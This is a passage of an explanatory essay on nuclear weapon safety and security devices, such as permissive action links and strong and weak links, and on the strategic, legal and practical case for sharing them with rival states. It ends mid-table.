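# Sharing safety and control technology with rival states to prevent accidental or unauthorised use

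## Accidental and unauthorised use, and the devices that prevent them

Safety and control technology for weapons consists of devices and procedures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The best-known example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. States usually keep such technology secret because explaining how a lock works reveals something about the weapon it protects. But they have sometimes shared it with rivals, because a rival's accidental launch does as much damage as a deliberate one. American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea of the PAL in the early 1960s, and later attempts at sharing involved France, Russia, China and Pakistan. Governments now face a similar choice about AI methods that could serve as safety devices or locks.

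The first American nuclear weapons hardly needed such devices. Crews kept the fissile core, the metal whose chain reaction produces the nuclear explosion, in a separate container. They usually inserted it in the aircraft's bomb bay during flight, according to Wolfgang (2012) in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*. Until then, a crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosive but not a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to the "sealed pit", a core enclosed in its shell of high explosive at the factory. Sealed weapons were easier to maintain, faster to use and suitable for missiles, where nobody can insert a core by hand. But every alert aircraft now carried a complete nuclear weapon, with only a few switches to prevent it from detonating. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, calls the older protection absolute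 against everything except deliberate human action, whereas the sealed pit meant that designers could only make an accidental nuclear explosion improbable.

### Accident and trespass

Accidental use means that a weapon or system causes harm without anyone deciding that it should. On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain, and the bomber's four nuclear bombs fell. The conventional explosive in two of them detonated on impact and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants.

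Unauthorised use occurs when someone deliberately uses a weapon or system without the authority to do so. The nuclear record offers only small examples because no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation has ever happened, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Stevens describes one from the late 1950s, when John Foster, later director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, visited a military site and saw a technician testing a warhead's electrical connector, apparently without permission. The technician probably meant no harm and the warhead did nothing, but someone with worse intentions could have had the same access.

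Safety technology covers devices and procedures against accidental use, and security technology covers those against unauthorised use, theft or seizure. Engineers can, at least in principle, put a number on the risk from fire because a fire, unlike a thief, cannot look for the weak point in a design or come back with better tools. Stevens writes that a probability has no real meaning for deliberate misuse, and that designers work instead from scenarios about who might try what.

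Accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon could start a war. The official American definition of a nuclear weapon accident, reproduced in Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), begins with accidental or unauthorised launches that "could create the risk of an outbreak of war". A government that detects an incoming missile, or a nuclear explosion on its soil, cannot observe the intention behind it. The rival will say it was a mistake, but so would an attacker who wanted to delay retaliation. If the government waits for better evidence, it may lose the forces it would retaliate with. Leaders might wait anyway in a calm period, but in a crisis the explosion would look like the attack they had been expecting for days.

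A state can also mistake its own accident for an attack. On 24 January 1961, four days after John F. Kennedy became president, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs came loose. Had one exploded, the new administration would have had to work out quickly whether the Soviet Union had struck the American coast. Others might have been making that judgement too, because "advance authorizations" for nuclear use already existed. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) describes a briefing Kennedy received on them the day before his inauguration. They were meant to ensure that the United States could respond to a surprise attack.

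### Always and never

Those advance authorisations serve one of two conflicting aims that recur throughout this subject. A nuclear force deters only if its weapons always work when validly ordered, but its owner also wants them never to work otherwise. Weaver uses the usual name for this conflict, the "always/never" problem. Every added lock serves "never" but puts "always" at some risk, because a lock that sticks in war makes the weapon unusable.

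Most of the devices are switches that stand open in the electrical line to the detonators. Adding switches makes a false path through the line less likely but a dud more likely. If *n* switches in a row fail independently, and each closes when it should not with probability *p*, all of them close wrongly with probability *pⁿ*. If each also sticks open when it should close with probability *q*, the chance of a dud rises by roughly *nq*. With three switches, and *p* and *q* both one in a thousand, the chance of a false path through the whole line is one in a billion, while the added chance of a dud is about three in a thousand.

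On these figures the trade-off is worthwhile, and American planners could accept a higher dud rate. They initially wanted fewer than one dud in 50,000, when there was material for only a few bombs. Stevens reports that a committee had relaxed the goal to one in a hundred by the early 1950s.

The armed services still often refused the trade. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory that makes the parts of a nuclear weapon work together, proposed a motion-sensing switch for missile warheads. An Army officer objected that it might interfere with arming during re-entry, so the engineers reversed the switch to respond to the launch instead. The Air Force accepted this version, but the Army never did. Weaver writes that military approval and money for safety improvements routinely took years and sometimes decades. Weaver, Wolfgang, Donnell and Stevens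 all write from Sandia, which had designed much of this equipment and wanted it adopted, so their account of military delay comes from one side of the dispute. The services had reason to be cautious, because nobody knows *q* for a new device until it has been in service for a long time.

The B61-5 bomb had a new safety switch that needed a special signal from the aircraft, but the old F-4 fighters on alert for NATO lacked the equipment to send it in flight. Stevens argued that the ground crew should give the signal late, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the switch during loading, so the bombs stood on alert in peacetime without one of their two protections against accidental detonation.

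A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, can work perfectly and still leave a state unable to use the weapon if the code never arrives, for instance because a first strike has killed the people who hold it. A state that fears such a strike has a rational reason to dislike PALs, however reliable they are.

### Locks against people

The outermost protection is a fence with guards. In early 1958 an Air Force safety group examined the warhead for the first American long-range missiles and concluded that a person with knowledge, time and intent could set it off, which left physical security as the main barrier. Building a fence requires no knowledge of the weapon, but a fence does not stop the people whose jobs put them inside it.

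The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or the controls that release it, each trained well enough to notice a wrong move by the other. In 1959 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, began to build the rule into its aircraft with a second switch that Sandia had proposed. The switch was in the cockpit, away from the arming control and wired in series with it, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. Two people can still conspire, or both be unfit, and Stevens traces the screening programme for nuclear personnel to an officer who saw early on that hardware alone would never be enough.

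Mechanical locks came next. One type was a locked cap over the connector through which electrical signals enter the warhead, so that nobody could plug anything in. In the early 1960s the Army put these caps on Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles already in the field. The cap changes nothing inside the weapon, so it only delays an intruder, and its value depends on how quickly guards can arrive.

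The first coded switch grew out of a safety problem. Most nuclear weapons fly to their targets, so a sensor can tell flight from storage, but this does not work for a demolition charge that soldiers carry to a bridge. For such weapons, Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented an electromechanical switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses that would not occur by chance. In December 1960, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory accompanied members of Congress on a trip during which they worried about who really had custody of American weapons in NATO countries. Agnew realised that the switch could address their concern if the soldiers beside the weapon did not know the pulse pattern.

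The early device, later named the Category A PAL, works in this order:

1. The switch inside the weapon stands open and breaks the arming line. The unit that holds the weapon does not hold the code.
2. The political authority decides on use, and headquarters sends the code to the unit.
3. The crew connects a controller to the weapon and enters the code, which the controller turns into pulses.
4. The pulses close the switch. The weapon is still not armed, but it will now respond to the ordinary arming signals.

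With Category A the crew had to do all this on the ground, before committing the weapon to its target. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in NATO support roles and told the laboratories to develop better ones. Sandia had first called the device a "prescribed" action link, but the armed services insisted on "permissive" so that the name would suggest they were being granted something.

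The better locks were hard to specify. Customers normally state the performance they need from a component, and engineers test against it. Stevens explains that nobody had defined the threats that a lock against clever people had to withstand. Sandia therefore had one group of engineers attack what another group had designed. The first switch survived about two weeks of attack at a facility of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, but an engineer in the inventor's division at Sandia then found a weakness that the agency had missed. This suggests that a state that copies only the outward behaviour of a PAL may own a lock with faults it does not know about.

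Later categories added longer codes and active defences. Category F, the late PAL described in the open literature, takes a twelve-digit code and locks after a limited number of wrong entries. If the limit were ten, a guesser's chance would be ten in a trillion. It works together with features that disable the weapon if someone tampers with it, so a thief who tries to bypass the code through the wiring is left with a weapon that will not explode without extensive repair. This protection must be built deep into the weapon, and its designers have to know which parts an intruder might bypass and which part, once disabled, cannot be replaced quickly.

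### Devices against accidents

An environmental sensing device (ESD) blocks arming unless the weapon has undergone the motions of a real delivery. In a missile warhead, it may be a small weight or piston that closes a switch only under the sustained acceleration of a launch. If the warhead falls from a truck, the jolt is too short to close the switch. An ESD also hinders some unauthorised acts, because someone tampering with a warhead in a bunker cannot easily reproduce the motion of a rocket flight.

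Bombs are harder to protect in this way, because a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft falls much like one that a crew has released. When an aircraft broke up at Goldsboro, one bomb's parachute opened as it would in a real attack, and Weaver reports that the accident damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. But loose wires, short circuits or a bored crew member could close such switches, and investigators had found weapons being flown with the switch already on.

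In 1968 Sandia set up a safety group that distrusted the existing parts and tested them in fire. Charred circuit boards conducted electricity, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. Designers had assumed that heat would melt soldered joints and disable the circuit. The group filled a room with the scorched boards and showed it to managers and visiting defence officials. The design method that followed, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, relies on two devices, the strong link and the weak link.

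Designers first surround the parts needed for detonation with a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. The only intended path through the barrier contains a strong link, a tough mechanical switch. It lets energy through only after receiving a complex pattern called the unique signal, which is not stored anywhere in the weapon. The crew supplies this signal when deliberately arming the weapon. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in the safe position. Lightning or a downed power line can deliver plenty of energy but has no realistic chance of producing the right pattern.

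The barrier and the strong links may still fail after long enough in burning jet fuel. To guard against this, designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early and permanently, for example by melting at a temperature well below the one that threatens the strong link. Wolfgang compares the pair to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire, where the ice cream melts long before the lock softens. Engineers call this the thermal race, and the weak link must fail first in every weapon. This method has a great advantage over older ones because the designer does not have to foresee the accident. In December 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing the weapons to severe cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not planned for.

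Strong and weak links guard against a nuclear explosion, but they would have done little to protect the fields at Palomares, where conventional explosive did the damage. A substitute, insensitive high explosive, is much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire. It usually gives less energy for its weight, so a designer cannot swap it in without making sure that the explosive shell and the nuclear core still suit each other. A panel whose advice appears in *Nuclear weapon safety* recommended it, along with fire-resistant cores, for all aircraft-launched bombs and cruise missiles.

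Sandia has always kept the coded switch and the strong link separate, although both close only when they receive a particular pattern. For safety, the line should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, but for control it should close as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the force is ready. Using a single switch would mean compromising between the two times, and a single fault in it would remove both protections.

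### The standards of 1968

Early American views on how safe nuclear weapons should be varied widely. One Pentagon study used natural disasters as a benchmark and proposed a limit of one accidental hydrogen-bomb explosion in 100,000 years and one accidental atomic-bomb explosion in 125 years. Another estimated that, in each decade with weapons loaded on aircraft, an accidental hydrogen-bomb explosion would have a one-in-five chance of happening and an accidental atomic-bomb explosion would be almost certain.

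By the mid-1960s a typical requirement allowed a chance of one in a million, and did not add one in a million of what. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed the political problem. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 of them, the national risk came to one in a hundred. On 14 March 1968 he issued new wording, which Wolfgang quotes and Stevens reproduces. Before the signal that begins arming, a premature nuclear detonation due to component malfunction may have a probability of at most:

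- one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million per weapon for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.

The minimum standard was much looser, one in 10,000, for the period between launch and the final arming signal. A companion rule, one-point safety, requires that if the conventional explosive detonates from any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million.

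For a stockpile of 4,000 weapons that just meet the standard, the combined risk in normal conditions is 4,000 × one in a billion, or one in 250,000 over the life of the stockpile. Spread over thirty years, that is about one in 7.5 million a year. Each weapon in each accident adds a risk of one in a million, so four such exposures equal the risk of keeping all 4,000 weapons in normal service for their entire lives. The crashes at Palomares, at Thule in Greenland and on the Indiana taxiway involved thirteen weapons. At the 1968 standard, the three crashes together would have carried more than three times the stockpile's lifetime risk in normal conditions.

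The risk of an accident depends more on how weapons are handled than on how many there are. The United States ended its airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, the day after the Thule crash in January 1968. This removed the risk of accidents on those flights and required no new components.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a million by testing, because that would take far more parts than the factories ever make. Designers therefore combine subsystems that each fail about once in a thousand. Donnell describes the usual arrangement as three subsystems, two of which must hold in an accident. Multiplying the failure rates of all three gives the one in a billion standard for normal conditions, and multiplying two gives the one in a million standard for accidents. This calculation is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. If one in ten of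 the accidents that defeat the first subsystem also defeats the second, both fail in one accident in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the standard. On this evidence, I would read the official figures as design targets rather than measured frequencies. Whether the weapons meet them depends on how well engineers have found and removed common causes of failure.

 

The standard also took much longer to meet than to write. Walske wrote in his letter that he understood it would not add to development time or cost, but as late as 1990, Weaver notes, only half of the weapons in the stockpile had the enhanced safety design. The standard's figures also cover only malfunctions, so a weapon could meet all of them and still be detonated by a thief who had the code.

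### How far each device reaches into the weapon

For a state considering helping a rival, the most important property of a device is its integration, meaning how closely it is tied to the design of the system it protects. The more integrated the device, the more the state reveals by explaining it. A fence can go round anything, but a strong link makes sense only to someone who knows which circuits lead to the detonators. The devices below are ordered from least to most integrated, a judgement based on how they work.

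| Device | Main danger it addresses | What fitting it requires people to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter fence and guards | Theft, seizure | The site, nothing about the weapon |
| Two-person rule | Unauthorised use by insiders | Who handles the weapon and when |
| Mechanical lock or connector cap | Unauthorised use | The outside of the weapon |
| Early coded switch (Category A PAL) | Unauthorised use | Where the arming line runs and how to interrupt it |
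| Environmental sensing device | Accidents, some tampering | The arming line and the motions of the missile or bomb in flight |
| Strong and weak links | Accidental nuclear explosion | The detonation-critical parts and how they behave in fire, impact and electrical faults |
| Insensitive high explosive | Accidental conventional explosion that scatters plutonium | How the explosive and the nuclear core work together |
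| Late PAL (Category F) | Unauthorised use by skilled people with time | The firing system, its possible bypasses, and how to disable the weapon |

The order of the last two rows is debatable. New explosive changes a central part of the weapon, but the designers of a late-model PAL must work out every way to make the weapon fire or fail, and few governments would want a rival to have that information.

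"Sharing" can mean four things. A state can share an idea, by revealing that a certain kind of lock exists and what it is for. It can give advice, for instance on how to guard a site or whether a proposed design is sensible. It can take part in joint engineering, where specialists from both states work on a device together. Or it can hand over finished hardware, ready to fit.

Which of these kinds of help is useful depends on the row of the table. Fences and guard procedures can readily be shared as hardware and advice. The principle of a coded switch can be stated in a sentence, and a competent weapons laboratory can do much with it. For devices lower in the table, knowing the principle leaves most of the engineering still to be done. The principle of the ESD is simple, yet when Sandia developed one model for most of its warheads, the piston had to fit its cylinder to within millionths of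 an inch. The effort to manufacture such parts led an engineer there, Willis Whitfield, to invent the modern clean room. Much of what made the device work was tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by working together and cannot get from written specifications. Joint engineering is therefore the help most likely to succeed for the devices at the bottom of the table, but it also shows each side the most about the other's weapons.

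## Deciding whether to help a rival, and whether help is feasible

American governments have given such help inconsistently. Harold Agnew, who realised in 1960 that a coded switch could settle Congress's worries about custody, came to think that every nuclear state should have one. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said in 2007, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, contrasts his view with American practice. The United States shared safety and security technology with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but withheld key techniques from China and Pakistan.

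### What the giver gains

The case for sharing rests on self-interest. If a rival launches a missile by accident, it flies towards its assigned target, which is probably in the country sharing the technology. If a rival's weapon explodes on the rival's own territory, the giver is the obvious suspect. The giver therefore benefits from a safer rival arsenal even if the rival stays hostile and offers nothing in return.

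The rival also wants to avoid accidents, since most of the victims would probably be its own citizens. But it counts mainly its own losses when it decides how much to spend on safeguards, so it will tend to spend less than its neighbours would like. It may also not know how to build good safeguards. Outside help can do a lot to supply that knowledge, but very little to make the rival care more about its neighbours' losses.

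Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), four American officers on a fellowship at Harvard, argue in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* that every nuclear state goes through a dangerous "nuclear adolescence" and that help could shorten it. They note that Kennedy's officials told him of more than 60 American incidents. They also repeat a report that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, once admitted that a stray Soviet missile had to be destroyed in flight over Alaska. The Alaska story is second-hand and may be wrong, but the general point does not depend on it. The United States learned much of what it knows about weapon safety from its own near misses, and a new nuclear state might have worse luck.

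The usual alternatives, economic sanctions and military strikes, do nothing to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Frketic and colleagues point out that sanctions do not make weapons safer and may reduce the money for guards and maintenance. A strike might set off the weapons it was meant to destroy, or provoke the state into using them.

Advocates also claim some side benefits. In *Safety, Security, and Stability*, a paper from the US Air Force's staff college, Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995) count influence and intelligence among the reasons to help. Frketic and colleagues hope the giver could later use its leverage to slow or reverse the recipient's weapons programme. This part of the case is weak, and it damages the rest, because a government that hears its rival describe locks as a source of intelligence and leverage has good reason to refuse them.

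### Encouraging the next nuclear state

Helping a state that has just built nuclear weapons may look like approval. Frketic and colleagues accept that the wish for status is one of the main reasons states want the bomb, and that help must therefore not look like a reward. But they reply that a government commits to the huge investment a weapons programme needs long before anyone offers it a permissive action link (PAL), so the prospect of receiving one would lead hardly any state to build a bomb.

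That argument is convincing about the recipient but less convincing about other states that are watching. A government still deciding whether to build a bomb will look at how the world treated the last one to do so. If several years of condemnation ended with American engineers arriving to help, the penalty for going nuclear looks smaller. The engineers may be a small part of that calculation, but their arrival shows that the United States no longer expects the recipient to give up its weapons.

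Research on other kinds of nuclear assistance gives limited guidance. According to *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, recent studies find that many forms of assistance make recipients more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The article argues that this work has overshadowed nuclear suppliers' role in preventing proliferation. Neither conclusion applies easily to locks, because help with reactors or fuel can give a state materials and skills it lacks for a bomb, whereas a coded switch is of no use to a state that has no bomb.

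Collins and colleagues ask whether it is hypocritical to urge non-proliferation on everyone while helping particular states that ignored that message. They answer by pointing to the alternatives, a catastrophic accident or terrorists obtaining a weapon. They do not rebut the charge of hypocrisy, but argue that hypocrisy is better than either outcome.

The charge has much less force for an established nuclear power, which nobody expects to disarm. In 1965 even a US government committee set up to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, chaired by the former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices. Dan Caldwell described this in a 1987 article in *Survival*, which Frketic and colleagues quote at length. The released text has a deletion just before the words "and safety devices",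 and a committee member's recollections led Caldwell to think that the missing words referred to PALs.

### Locks and readiness

I find risk compensation the hardest objection to dismiss. This is the tendency to take more risks when a protective measure makes each one safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car safety rules, including the requirement to fit seat belts. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths because, although occupants were more likely to survive a crash, drivers took more risks and some of the harm moved to pedestrians. More encouragingly, a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, and found no significant sign that people who wore them drove more carelessly.

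Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, warned that locks might lead a government to keep its nuclear forces more ready for use. A government that fears losing control of its weapons may keep the warheads in pieces, away from the missiles and watched by a few trusted people. Once it trusts its locks, it can assemble the warheads, mount them and send them out to ordinary units. Frketic and colleagues call this trade-off between safety and readiness the most widely recognised drawback of giving help.

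The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may be an example of the restraint that locks could remove. According to Caldwell, the Soviet Union did not put its missile forces on full alert, and the Kennedy administration believed that one reason was Soviet leaders' lack of confidence in their own control procedures. The administration concluded that Moscow ought to know about PALs. But if its belief was right, better locks would have removed a reason for Soviet caution, which is an argument against sharing them. American officials were guessing at Soviet motives, though, and may have guessed wrong.

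An illustrative calculation shows how much extra readiness it takes to cancel the benefit of a device. Call each day that a weapon spends ready for use an alert-day, and suppose that every alert-day carries the same small chance of an accident. Total risk is then roughly the chance per alert-day times the number of alert-days. If a device removes a fraction *e* of the chance, and its arrival leads the recipient to multiply its alert-days by *k*, then

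new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − *e*) × *k*

Sharing a device lowers the total risk only if *k*, the factor by which alert-days increase, is less than 1 ÷ (1 − *e*), where *e* is the fraction of the risk per alert-day that the device removes. If the device removes 80%, sharing breaks even when alert-days increase fivefold.

| Chance removed per alert-day | Break-even growth in alert-days | Total risk if alert-days triple | Total risk if alert-days grow sixfold |
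|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times the old risk | 3 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 0.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |

Whether a fivefold increase in alert-days is plausible depends on where the recipient starts. If a state that readies each weapon for ten days a year, for exercises, moves to permanent alert, its alert-days grow more than thirty-six times, and even with the 80% device its total risk is about seven times what it was. A state whose missiles already stand ready all year cannot add alert-days without building more weapons. The objection is therefore strongest for new, small arsenals kept in storage, and weakest for a superpower on constant alert. On Caldwell's account, the Soviet Union in 1962 was still some way from constant alert.

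The break-even point of five also assumes that the shared device removes 80% of the whole danger. A single device rarely does, and a PAL, for example, gives no protection against a fire. If unauthorised use and accidents each make up half of the danger, a PAL that removes 80% of the risk of unauthorised use removes only 40% of the total. The break-even point then drops to about 1.7, and a tripling of alert-days, which is harmless in the table, raises total risk by 80%. A giver that expects its rival to raise readiness should therefore be wary of sharing a lock against unauthorised use without also sharing protection against accidents.

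The formula does not cover some dangers of readiness. A force on alert can launch in response to a false warning, and a PAL will not prevent this because the leaders themselves will send the code.

The best reply to Feaver's warning is that governments raise readiness mainly because they fear a first strike, and would do so with or without good locks. *k* should therefore include only the growth that the device itself causes. If the recipient was going to put its missiles on alert anyway, *k* is one and the device brings its full benefit. But nobody can observe what the recipient would have done without help. A giver could make help conditional on keeping weapons off alert, but it could not take back an idea it had already shared if the rival broke that promise.

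### Secrets and politics at home

A state that explains to a rival how its nuclear weapons are locked may also teach the rival how to bypass the locks. This mattered for American weapons in Europe, which Soviet troops might have captured in a war. If those troops had understood the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on the weapons, they would have needed less time to bypass it.

A good lock stays secure even when an enemy knows how it works, because its security depends on the code, which the giver never shares. But designers cannot be sure that their lock is good. The first American coded switch had a weakness that the government's own code-breakers missed, and a rival with the drawings could have looked for others. A cautious giver would explain the principle, or an old model, and keep the circuits of its current locks secret. Frketic and colleagues cite a similar view from Dean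 Acheson, later secretary of state and an early supporter of talks with the Soviets about atomic energy. He stressed that such talks need not go much beyond information that was already available.

Acheson's rule works well for the idea of a coded switch. It fails for a late-model PAL, whose useful details are the secret ones.

Offers of help also need political support at home, where opponents in the legislature can ask why taxpayers should make an enemy's missiles more dependable. Frketic and colleagues treat domestic support as the first hurdle for any such offer, and they find a discouraging precedent in the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid from 1991 to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Supporters presented the programme to Congress as a way to destroy a foe's arsenal, yet its budget still shrank in 1995. It would be harder to win support for help that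 makes weapons safer without removing them.

Allies may also object. If the United States helped North Korea with safety, Japan and South Korea might well see it as a hostile act.

None of this costs much compared with an arms race, and the resistance to it baffled some officials. In 1971 John Morse, a former Pentagon official responsible for European and NATO affairs, wrote about nuclear safety cooperation with France that he found it hard to understand why his government had not pressed the matter earlier. He thought such help was right for interested allies at all times and for potential enemies "on occasions" (quoted in Ding). The form of the help also affects how much political opposition it meets. A public talk about how a lock works in principle needs no budget line and no shipment to an enemy's laboratory, so opponents have little to vote against.

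### Condemn, strike or assist

Despite his warning about readiness, Feaver did not oppose all help. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) built formal models to work out when help is the right choice. They begin with a side effect of non-proliferation policy. When the United States and its partners deny materials to states that want the bomb, those that persist are more likely to end up with unsafe arsenals.

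The players are the United States and a state that is acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States can keep condemning the programme and hope that the state gives it up, attack to destroy the programme, or concede the point and help with safety. Feaver and Niou find that the best choice depends on three factors:

- American preferences. The United States may be a purist, for which stopping proliferation comes first, or a pragmatist, which will settle for a safer arsenal.
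- The other state's type, meaning its size, its affinity with the United States and its tolerance for risk.
- The phase that the programme has reached: before the state has made a weapon, after that but before deployment, during deployment, or after full deployment.

A simplified set of payoffs, which leaves out much of what Feaver and Niou model, illustrates how these factors affect the decision. In this example, the loss to the United States is zero if the other state ends up without nuclear weapons. If the state keeps them, the United States suffers a loss *H* from facing a hostile nuclear power and a loss *D* from the danger of accidental or unauthorised use.

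| American choice | Expected cost to the United States |
|---|---|
| Condemn | (1 − *p*) × (*H* + *D*), where *p* is the chance that the state gives up its weapons |
| Strike | *S*, which covers the war, retaliation and the chance of failure |
| Assist | *H* + (1 − *r*) × *D* + *N*, where *r* is the share of the danger that help removes and *N* is the damage to non-proliferation policy |

This version assumes that help ends any chance of disarmament. Assisting then beats condemning when

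*r* × *D* > *p* × (*H* + *D*) + *N*

Help is justified only if the danger it removes outweighs the lost chance of disarmament plus the damage to policy, *N*. Suppose *H* is 40, the danger *D* is 10, and help removes half of that danger, a benefit of 5. For a small state early in its programme, with a one-in-five chance of giving it up, the lost chance of disarmament already counts for 10 before *N* is added, so the United States should keep condemning the programme. A purist would also give *N* a high value, which strengthens the case against helping.

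If the rival has been a great nuclear power for years, condemnation has practically no chance of disarming it. Helping it does little damage to non-proliferation policy, because everyone already treats it as a nuclear state. A strike would mean nuclear war, so *S* is enormous. Treating *p* and *N* as zero reduces the condition to *r* × *D* > 0, so any device that really lowers the danger is worth sharing. *H* drops out because the United States has to live with the rival's arsenal whether it helps or not, however hostile the rival is.

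That result contradicts the intuition that a state should help its friends first and its worst enemy last. It holds only if *r* is still positive after any change in the rival's behaviour. In the earlier example with an 80% device and a sixfold rise in alert-days, *r* is minus 0.2, so helping does harm. *H* could also matter again if reliable locks let the rival threaten others more freely.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea separately, as a signalling game in which each side is unsure of the other's type and learns about it from the other's actions. North Korea would like the United States never to attack, whether the United States is a purist or a pragmatist, while the United States would like North Korea never to deploy its weapons, whatever its type. An early offer of locks would weaken the American position, since North Korea could infer that it faced a pragmatist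 and had little to fear.

Designers can fit a strong link or a late-model permissive action link most easily before they have settled the weapon's design, which is also when an offer of help does the most harm to non-proliferation. Once the weapons are fully deployed, an offer does little political damage, but the recipient may have to take finished warheads apart to use the technology.

### What the law allows

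American law has restricted such help since 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act prohibited the transfer of nuclear information or materials to any other state, with severe penalties. The ban covered even Britain, which had worked with the United States on the wartime bomb, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee protested to President Truman before Truman signed the act. In 1954 Congress allowed the government to tell allies about the effects and characteristics of nuclear weapons. In 1958 it also allowed the government to give them Restricted Data, the legal category that includes the design and manufacture of weapons.

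An American official who wants to explain a lock to a rival, rather than an ally, must generally keep to unclassified information or have the details declassified first. Frketic and colleagues cite a 1994 law that requires officials who license arms exports to consider whether an item would contribute to an arms race or help to develop weapons of mass destruction, and they argue that safety equipment for existing weapons would pass this test. That is plausible for vault doors and alarms. But an export licence does not release Restricted Data, which is defined by its subject, whatever the motive for sharing it, so the devices built deepest into the weapon remain the hardest to share legally.

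The second limit is Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. It also promises not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons, or control over them. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. It treats every other state as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if that state has nuclear weapons. Giving India or Pakistan a lock for their weapons may therefore break the second promise, which does not apply to help for China.

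Stephen Miller, who directed a Harvard programme on international security, argued in 1993 that giving these later nuclear states information or technology related to nuclear weapons would breach American obligations, even if concern for safety were the only motive. Frketic and colleagues quote him and reply that the weapons already exist, so a lock does not help anyone manufacture or acquire them. They cite a July 1968 letter in which Secretary of State Dean Rusk described the purpose of Article I as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

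They have more trouble with the word "control". They read the treaty as forbidding help with control that makes nuclear weapons easier to use, and say that locks make them harder to use. The distinction is less clear than they suggest. A PAL makes a weapon harder for a rogue crew to use, but if leaders hand assembled weapons to field units because the weapons have PALs, the force also becomes readier for war.

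Whether safety assistance amounts to help with manufacture seems to depend largely on the device. Advice on fences and guard rosters can hardly be described that way. To share a strong link or a late PAL, however, engineers have to discuss the firing system, and if the recipient is still producing warheads, they are in effect advising it on how to build the next one. Miller's reading looks stronger in such cases. Frketic and colleagues limit their proposal to existing weapons, but knowledge about one warhead carries over to its successor.

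### Why willingness is not enough

Help is feasible only if the recipient wants it, a condition the models leave out, and even friends may not want it. Frketic and colleagues report strong evidence that the United States demonstrated PALs to the British, who chose not to adopt them. Sidney Graybeal, who helped negotiate the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war, told Caldwell in an interview that the American side had been ready to provide information about PALs. The Soviet delegates showed no interest, so the Americans did not provide it.

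Earlier explanations of why states withhold safety technology focused on the giver's motives, especially its concerns about political damage and proliferation. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that even when both governments are willing, whether help is feasible also depends on the technology. States can share simple devices with little contact. To share complex ones, engineers have to pass on tacit knowledge without revealing sensitive information, which they can do only if sustained technical cooperation has taught them to trust one another.

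Engineers in a rival state that wants strong and weak links already know the principle, which is in the open literature. They still have to work out where the barrier should run in their own warhead, how its wiring behaves when it chars, and which tests would show that the weak link always fails first. Good advice on any of this depends on the warhead, so they must describe part of it, which reveals how it might fail. The American engineers have a similar problem because their best answers come from experience with American warheads, and a helpful reply can inadvertently reveal a design secret.

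Officials who exchange written questions handle such conversations badly, because refusing is the safe response to anything doubtful. Engineers who have worked together for years do better. They know which subjects the other side cannot discuss, can rephrase a question so that a colleague can answer it, and have some sense of when a question is really an attempt to gather intelligence. This kind of trust is an expectation about how particular people will behave. It develops through frequent meetings, and the two governments do not have to be friends.

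Ding's argument leads to a different forecast for each combination of device and relationship, assuming that the giver is willing:

| | Little technical cooperation | Sustained technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple device, such as the principle of a coded switch | Sharing is feasible | Sharing is feasible |
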